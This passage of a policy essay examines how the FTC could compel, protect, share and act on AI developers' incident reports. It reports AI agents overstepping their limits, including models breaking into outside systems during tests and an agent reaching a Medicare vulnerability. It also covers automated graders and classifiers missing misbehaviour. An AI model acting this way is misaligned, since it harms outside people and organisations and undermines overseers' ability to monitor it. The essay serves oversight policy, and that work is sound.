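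Australia had no suitable power of its own. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that, according to its data breach plans, Services Australia can't legally compel outside organizations to share information about breaches. The federal auditor recommended a new duty to report incidents involving identifiers from Medicare or Centrelink, the welfare service. That duty wouldn't have helped here, because it is meant for organizations that lose such data from their own systems, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent reached personal information.

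A warning a few weeks earlier would still have been useful, because the weakness the agent found presumably stayed open until September, and a person with worse intentions could have used it.

### Ways to check an answer

The simplest check is to compare companies, provided the regulator also compares how thoroughly each one searched for incidents. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents of several kinds by mid-October, and Anthropic's search found four break-ins. Those numbers don't show which company has the safer models. A competitor that reported no incidents after reading a few thousand transcripts would deserve more questions than either company.

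Outside evaluators can supply information missing from a developer's answers. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. FTC staff who learned this from Anthropic could ask the partner which other developers had used its tests, and then ask those developers what their models had done. Cloud providers may have records of a run's timing, its computing power and the outside addresses it contacted, but they are less likely to know what the model was trying to do.

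Interviews are the best way to find out what a search left out. Anthropic described its own omission candidly, but a less forthcoming company could write that it had "conducted a comprehensive review" and give no details. The engineer who wrote the search would know which folders it covered, and FTC staff could use a civil investigative demand to ask the engineer directly.

Whistleblowers may matter more in AI than they did in the car and chemical industries. OpenAI employees spoke up about the agents on the German wiki, but they went to journalists. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but an employee worried about the Medicare breach couldn't be sure it qualified. Legislators could fix this by also protecting anyone, including a contractor, who tells a regulator that a company's answer to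 a compulsory demand is false or incomplete. That person would then have to judge only whether the answer was true and complete, not whether the danger was catastrophic.

Random sampling is a poor way to audit logs for rare events. If each of Anthropic's four break-ins had occupied one transcript out of 481 million, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. An auditor would do better to test the company's search, for example by planting 100 invented break-ins among copies of the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Anthropic's wider scan found the four cases it already knew about, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches half of all break-ins would still catch all four one time in 16.

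Independent tests are the only method here that doesn't depend on the developer's records, so a regulator that can run them learns how a model behaves whether or not the developer knows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its findings on August 4.

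The same case shows the risk, since the government's own test harmed outsiders. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, then its standard practice, but has since stopped. Small tests also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaved once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs would have about a 4% chance of showing it.

Testing would be especially useful for finding safeguards that have stopped working without the developer noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, points out an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so a sworn statement during that time that the filters were working would have been sincere. An outside tester who sent a batch of forbidden requests every month might well have found the gap in the first month.

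### Whether regulators can read the records

All of this assumes that the regulator has staff who can understand the answers. Anthropic's August report alone runs to 186 pages, and METR's specialists weren't sure what some of the evidence behind it meant. An agency made up mostly of lawyers and economists could receive everything it asked for and still overlook the most important page, as NHTSA's staff did with the trooper's report on GM's ignition switch. Even the EU's AI Office, which exists to do this work, had fewer than a third of its staff working on AI safety shortly before enforcement began.

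A lack of technical expertise is a serious problem for an agency that demands raw logs, but much less so for one that asks when a failure happened, who knew, and what the company did next. Anyone can work out from the Australian emails that OpenAI waited at least 29 days. A lack of expertise wasn't what held up Services Australia either. Its technical staff confirmed the vulnerability four days after they first saw the email, with a weekend in between. The email had gone to an inbox that they checked once a day.

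Governments can also hire experts, as Britain did for AISI, or contract with outside groups. METR already knows how to read these records, but its access depends on the developers' goodwill. A regulator could obtain the records under its own legal powers and pay METR or a similar group to review them, which would give the reviewers less reason to stay on good terms with the company. They might still hesitate to offend a developer whose cooperation they wanted for other work, so the regulator should use more than one group.

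AI models can do some of the reading. Anthropic couldn't have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts by hand, and a regulator couldn't either. But an AI-run search missed the fourth break-in, and OpenAI's automated grader let the hospital data theft pass in some of its judgments. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and makes more cheating likely. A regulator that uses AI to sort a developer's logs should use a model from a different company and have people read a sample of the logs it dismissed.

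An agency with no engineers can begin by asking for dates, decisions and the share of runs that a developer monitors. It should hire at least a few engineers before it asks for logs, because it will need their help to decide which logs to request.

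## Protecting, sharing and publishing the answers

Engineers could help the FTC understand a developer's answers, but the law limits who the agency can show those answers to. Congress wrote most of these limits for ordinary business secrets, and they work poorly for AI safety records.

### What the FTC may publish

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, lets the FTC publish any of its information that is "in the public interest". It can't publish trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential.

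Congress added the ban on publishing confidential commercial information in 1980, in the same Act that limited the Line of Business program. Before then, the FTC could publish anything it thought expedient except trade secrets and customers' names, which helps explain how it could print the meatpackers' private letters. If the FTC found similar letters at an AI developer today, it would probably have to keep them out of a published study, though it could still use them as evidence in a case.

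The Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a freedom of information case, giving the word roughly its everyday meaning of information that the owner customarily keeps private. If judges read Section 6(f) the same way, a developer's test results would count as confidential largely because the developer hadn't published them. An employee's warning that a model is unsafe is harder to describe as commercial information, but a developer's lawyers would certainly argue that it is.

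In its 2025 chatbot order, the FTC promised to report confidential information only "on an aggregate or anonymous basis". Under Section 21 of the FTC Act, a company gets ten days' notice before a disclosure and can use that time to ask a federal judge to block it. Every recipient therefore has a reason to mark all its answers confidential. Staff should ask recipients to justify each marking when the answers arrive, so that they aren't still arguing about the markings when the report is ready.

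Journalists can't easily use freedom of information requests to get around these rules, because freedom of information law also exempts confidential commercial information. One newspaper's request did, however, expose General Motors' evasive answers about fatal crashes.

### Who else can see the answers

The ten-day notice doesn't apply when the FTC passes an answer to another enforcement agency. The table shows who can get confidential answers and on what terms.

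| Who wants the answers | Conditions | How this works for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement agency | It certifies that it will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement | The Justice Department qualifies; the standards agency NIST probably doesn't |
| State law enforcement agency | The same | An attorney general qualifies; California's emergency services office probably doesn't |
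| Foreign law enforcement agency | Similar assurances, and usually a case about fraud, deception or something close to them | Doubtful for the EU's AI Office |
| A chamber or committee of Congress | It asks, and the FTC tells the company at once if the material is marked confidential | The committee can have the full answers |
| Individual legislators, researchers and the public | They have no right to confidential material | They have to wait for a report |

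These rules leave out some of the officials who would understand the answers best. NIST helped write the government's definition of a control incident and has staff who test models, but it doesn't enforce any law. The FTC could ask the developer's permission to consult NIST, or borrow NIST engineers and bring them under the FTC's secrecy rules.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also one of the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which mostly makes policy. On a plain reading of Section 6(f), he can't give the task force's security and defense officials a developer's confidential answers for use in making policy.

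Sharing with foreign agencies depends on a temporary law, which Congress last renewed until September 2027. The same law lets the FTC use its investigative powers for a foreign agency that asks in writing. The FTC must consider whether the other country would do the same in return, and whether the conduct hurt a significant number of people. The law deals with deceptive commercial practices and similar conduct, so an Australian agency seeking help with the Medicare breach might not qualify.

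The FTC can also send evidence of a possible federal crime to the Attorney General. If a developer frankly listed the servers its agents had entered, that list could reach a prosecutor. A computer crime case would be hard to prove if nobody had told the agents to break in, but a cautious lawyer would still consider the risk of prosecution before approving the list.

Committees of Congress have the easiest access to the answers, and the FTC's promises to a company don't bind them. A committee could read an answer aloud at a hearing. Members who write to a company on their own, as Pat Ryan and Greg Casar did to OpenAI, don't have this access.

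### Why anonymity works badly for AI

The FTC sent the chatbot order to only seven companies, so it would be hard to keep any one of them anonymous. If staff wrote about "a company whose main business is chatbots with fictional personalities", anyone who follows the industry would think of Character.AI.

Totals can also reveal an individual company's answers, especially when its competitors have voluntarily published theirs. Suppose the FTC reports that three developers recorded 90 incidents between them, and two of them have already published complete lists of 19 and 21. Readers can work out that the third had 50.

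Publishing some details would also help attackers. If the FTC described exactly how a tester got past a model's safeguards, readers could copy the method. Section 6(f) doesn't mention this danger, but the FTC may publish only what is in the public interest, so it has good reason to withhold a working attack. It could still publish what the safeguard was supposed to prevent, how long it failed and whether the developer has fixed it.

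Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. That works less well for AI, because a developer may have no reliable repair, and the same attack may work on a competitor's model. Ideally, the FTC would warn the competitor before anything is published. But the details of the attack may be the first developer's confidential information, and because a competitor isn't a law enforcement agency, FTC staff would need that developer's consent to share them. Staff should ask for this consent in the original order.

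Withholding too much would also prevent outsiders from checking the FTC's conclusions. If the FTC reported that five of seven developers monitored their agents adequately, outside researchers couldn't check what "adequately" meant or whether the logs supported the finding. METR and Anthropic disagreed about parts of the same confidential evidence, so an agency with fewer specialists could easily be wrong. The FTC could publish its definitions and methods in full and temporarily hire a few outside researchers to repeat the analysis under its secrecy rules.

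### Australia's named answers

Australia's eSafety Commissioner publishes many answers company by company. The office's first report on its compulsory notices, in December 2022, covered answers about child sexual abuse material from Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and Omegle. It showed that Snap took an average of four minutes to respond to a user's report of such material, while Microsoft took two days. Under the FTC's approach, readers would more likely have learned only that response times varied widely.

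Naming companies puts pressure on the slow ones and helps outsiders check the figures. When a regulator publishes a figure under a company's name, a former employee or supplier can recognize that it's wrong and correct it, which they couldn't do without knowing which company it came from.

A ranking can be unfair because two companies may start timing at different moments. A company that knows its number will be published also has more reason to define it favorably. Some details about detection have to stay secret because offenders could use them.

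The FTC could do something similar for a few plain facts, such as the date of each incident and the date the developer told the people affected. It would need the companies' consent, or an amendment to Section 6(f) stating that these facts aren't confidential. An amendment would be better, because the developers with the worst records are the least likely to consent.

### Express Scripts' suit over the pharmacy report

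Express Scripts, one of the pharmacy benefit managers in the FTC's study, sued the agency two months after the first interim report. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) called the report biased, arbitrary and defamatory, and argued that publishing it didn't meet Section 6(f)'s public-interest requirement. The company asked the court to set the report aside, order the FTC to remove it from its websites and bar Lina Khan, then the chair, from matters involving the company, according to Big Molecule Watch (2024).

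Much of the complaint concerned Khan. As a law student in 2016, she had written that a conflict of interest at PBMs kept drug prices high. Within two weeks of the vote to start the study, she spoke at an event cohosted by a pharmacists' lobby group. According to the company, the audience cheered her criticism of PBMs. Officials usually take office with opinions, and an old article is poor evidence that she ignored what the study found. The speech is more damaging because she gave it before the companies had answered.

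Express Scripts also complained that more than three quarters of the report's citations were to public sources, although the PBMs had handed over millions of documents. The criticism is reasonable given how much the FTC demanded, but confidentiality partly explains the reliance on public sources. The FTC can cite a public comment in full but can describe a confidential contract only in general terms.

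Express Scripts' best point was about anonymity. The FTC had complained that several unnamed PBMs hadn't answered properly. Express Scripts insisted that it had complied long before, and that the FTC had acknowledged this verbally. If that's true, the FTC hurt a company that had done what it asked by not naming the slow ones. A report that "one developer" had switched off a safeguard would similarly cast suspicion on every AI company in the study.

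The FTC argued that an interim report isn't a final agency action and has no legal effect of its own, according to MLex's *US FTC moves to dismiss Express Scripts' case over PBM report* (2024). This argument is strong, because a federal appeals court rejected the tobacco industry's challenge to an EPA report on secondhand smoke for much the same reason in 2002, even though that was a final report.

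No judge appears to have decided whether the argument succeeds here. In April 2025 the judge asked whether Khan's departure affected the case (Law360's *Express Scripts, Inc. v. The Federal Trade Commission et al* (2024)). In August he denied the FTC's motion to dismiss but left it free to try again, and paused the suit until an appeals court ruled in the PBMs' separate challenge to the insulin case (MLex's *US FTC denied dismissal of Express Scripts' defamation claims* (2025)). Both sides dropped that challenge in July 2026, before the appeals court ruled, according to Healthcare Dive. In the latest known step, Express Scripts and the FTC jointly asked to keep the suit on hold (MLex's *Express Scripts, US FTC seek stay extension in case over PBM report*).

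The suit didn't stop the FTC from publishing its second interim report, so the legal risk of publishing looks modest. An AI developer might still decide that suing is worthwhile. Express Scripts said that people suing it had begun to cite the report, and that state regulators and congressional committees had sent it new demands. OpenAI already faces many private suits, and Anthropic has been selling shares to the public, so a critical FTC report could cost either company far more than suing the agency would.

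The FTC can reduce the risk with little effort. Commissioners should not comment on the companies until the FTC has received their answers, and staff should show each company the passages about it and allow two weeks for factual corrections.

### Political control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Express Scripts argued that the Constitution didn't allow Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired, an argument that later succeeded in a different case. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

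On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners without cause. The majority reasoned that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, all of which is executive work, so its commissioners must answer to the elected president. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected commissioners from such firings. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of law.

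A president who dislikes a study can now replace FTC commissioners until a majority votes to drop it. A president can also push for a study, which isn't always bad, as Woodrow Wilson's order for the meatpacking inquiry shows. The danger for AI oversight is that the same president now controls both the FTC and government purchasing, while the government buys models from some developers and quarrels with others.

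A long study is also likely to outlast the people who started it. If the FTC begins one at a random point in a four-year presidential term and takes 25 months, its median time to a final report, there is about a 52% chance that an inauguration will come before the study ends.

Some work survives a change of administration. The FTC ordered the social media study in the last weeks of Trump's first term and published it under President Biden. It sued over insulin prices under Khan and settled with Express Scripts in Trump's second term, though it announced that the deal would "advance the Trump Administration's key healthcare priorities". The surveillance pricing study has had no known findings since three days before Trump returned to office. New leaders may have dropped it, or it may only be slow, and the FTC doesn't have to tell anyone which.

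The loss of minority commissioners also matters. Express Scripts took some of its best material from Republican commissioners' statements criticizing the pharmacy report. The three commissioners who approved the chatbot study were all Republicans, so if they slant a report or never publish it, no colleague from the other party can object.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority vote, before an agency acts. It warns that such rules could leave an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a serious drawback in AI oversight. Congress would do better to order a study of AI developers by statute and set a publication date, much as it required yearly reports on cigarette advertising. A president could still influence the report but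 would have more difficulty suppressing it.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's prospectus had warned of disproportionate scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the FTC's October demands for testimony appeared to confirm that warning. The agency sent the demands on the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering.

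The government has given other reasons for its actions. The FTC says it is investigating possible harm to consumers. In June 2026, officials imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Semafor reported that the White House had worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, and that Anthropic had dismissed the concern. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), it explained that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider.

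Each reason is plausible by itself. Few large buyers want only one supplier, and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. But the Pentagon made its change after a dispute over how it could use Claude, including Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons, so the official explanation is probably incomplete. Anthropic's warning is also weak evidence, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

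It's useful to ask whether the government treated similar companies alike. The FTC sent demands to other companies too, but named only Anthropic when it confirmed the demands for testimony. The publicity therefore looks more selective than the demands do. Google isn't known to have received a demand for documents, despite Gemini's break-ins. That could be favoritism, or the FTC may not have reached Google yet.

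Asking every developer the same questions in a study would help Congress and the courts see whether the government was treating companies unequally, for example by restricting only one of four companies with equally weak safeguards.

### Turning answers into action

The table sets out what the FTC can do with a finding, based largely on the FTC's overview of its powers.

| Route | What it needs | Effect on developers |
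|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Good evidence and the agency's approval | Not binding |
| Settlement | Reason to believe a company broke the law, its agreement, and 30 days for public comment | One company must obey or pay penalties |
| Contested case | Proof before an administrative judge, then a Commission decision that survives any appeal | One company must obey, and others can become liable |
| Injunction | A judge's agreement that a company is breaking the law or about to | One company must stop |
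| Rule | Evidence that an unfair or deceptive practice is widespread, and public hearings | The whole industry must obey |
| Bill | Votes in both chambers, and usually the president's signature | Whatever Congress decides |

Suppose a study of seven developers finds that four let agents use the internet overnight with nobody monitoring them. The FTC could proceed as follows.

1. **Deal with urgent harm.** If the answers show that an agent entered someone's computer and the owner doesn't know, staff should press the developer to tell the owner that week. They shouldn't wait for the report.

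2. **Check the finding.** Each of the four companies gets two weeks to correct the facts.

3. **Publish guidance.** Within a month or two, the FTC can describe what adequate monitoring involves, using examples that don't identify anyone. A developer could ignore it, but would then have trouble claiming that it hadn't known about the risk.

4. **Look for a violation.** If one of the four had advertised round-the-clock monitoring, it may have deceived its customers. Staff would open an investigation, use civil investigative demands to question the engineers, and ask the commissioners to approve a complaint.

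5. **Decide whether to settle.** A settlement is quicker and can require regular safety reports. But if the FTC wins a contested case instead, it can send the decision to the other developers, which then face civil penalties if they knowingly do the same thing. It can't do that with a settlement.

6. **Consider a rule.** Four companies out of seven is decent evidence that the practice is widespread. The FTC must also show that it is unfair or deceptive, and hold hearings where interested parties can cross-examine witnesses to a limited extent. This could easily take years, so the rule should require developers to monitor their agents without specifying the software.

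7. **Send Congress a draft.** Consumer law may not cover some of the dangers in unreleased models. Section 6(f) lets the FTC recommend legislation, and it should supply actual wording. Before sending a definition of a reportable incident, staff can test it on the incidents in the developers' answers and tell Congress how many it would have caught, and which serious ones it would have missed.
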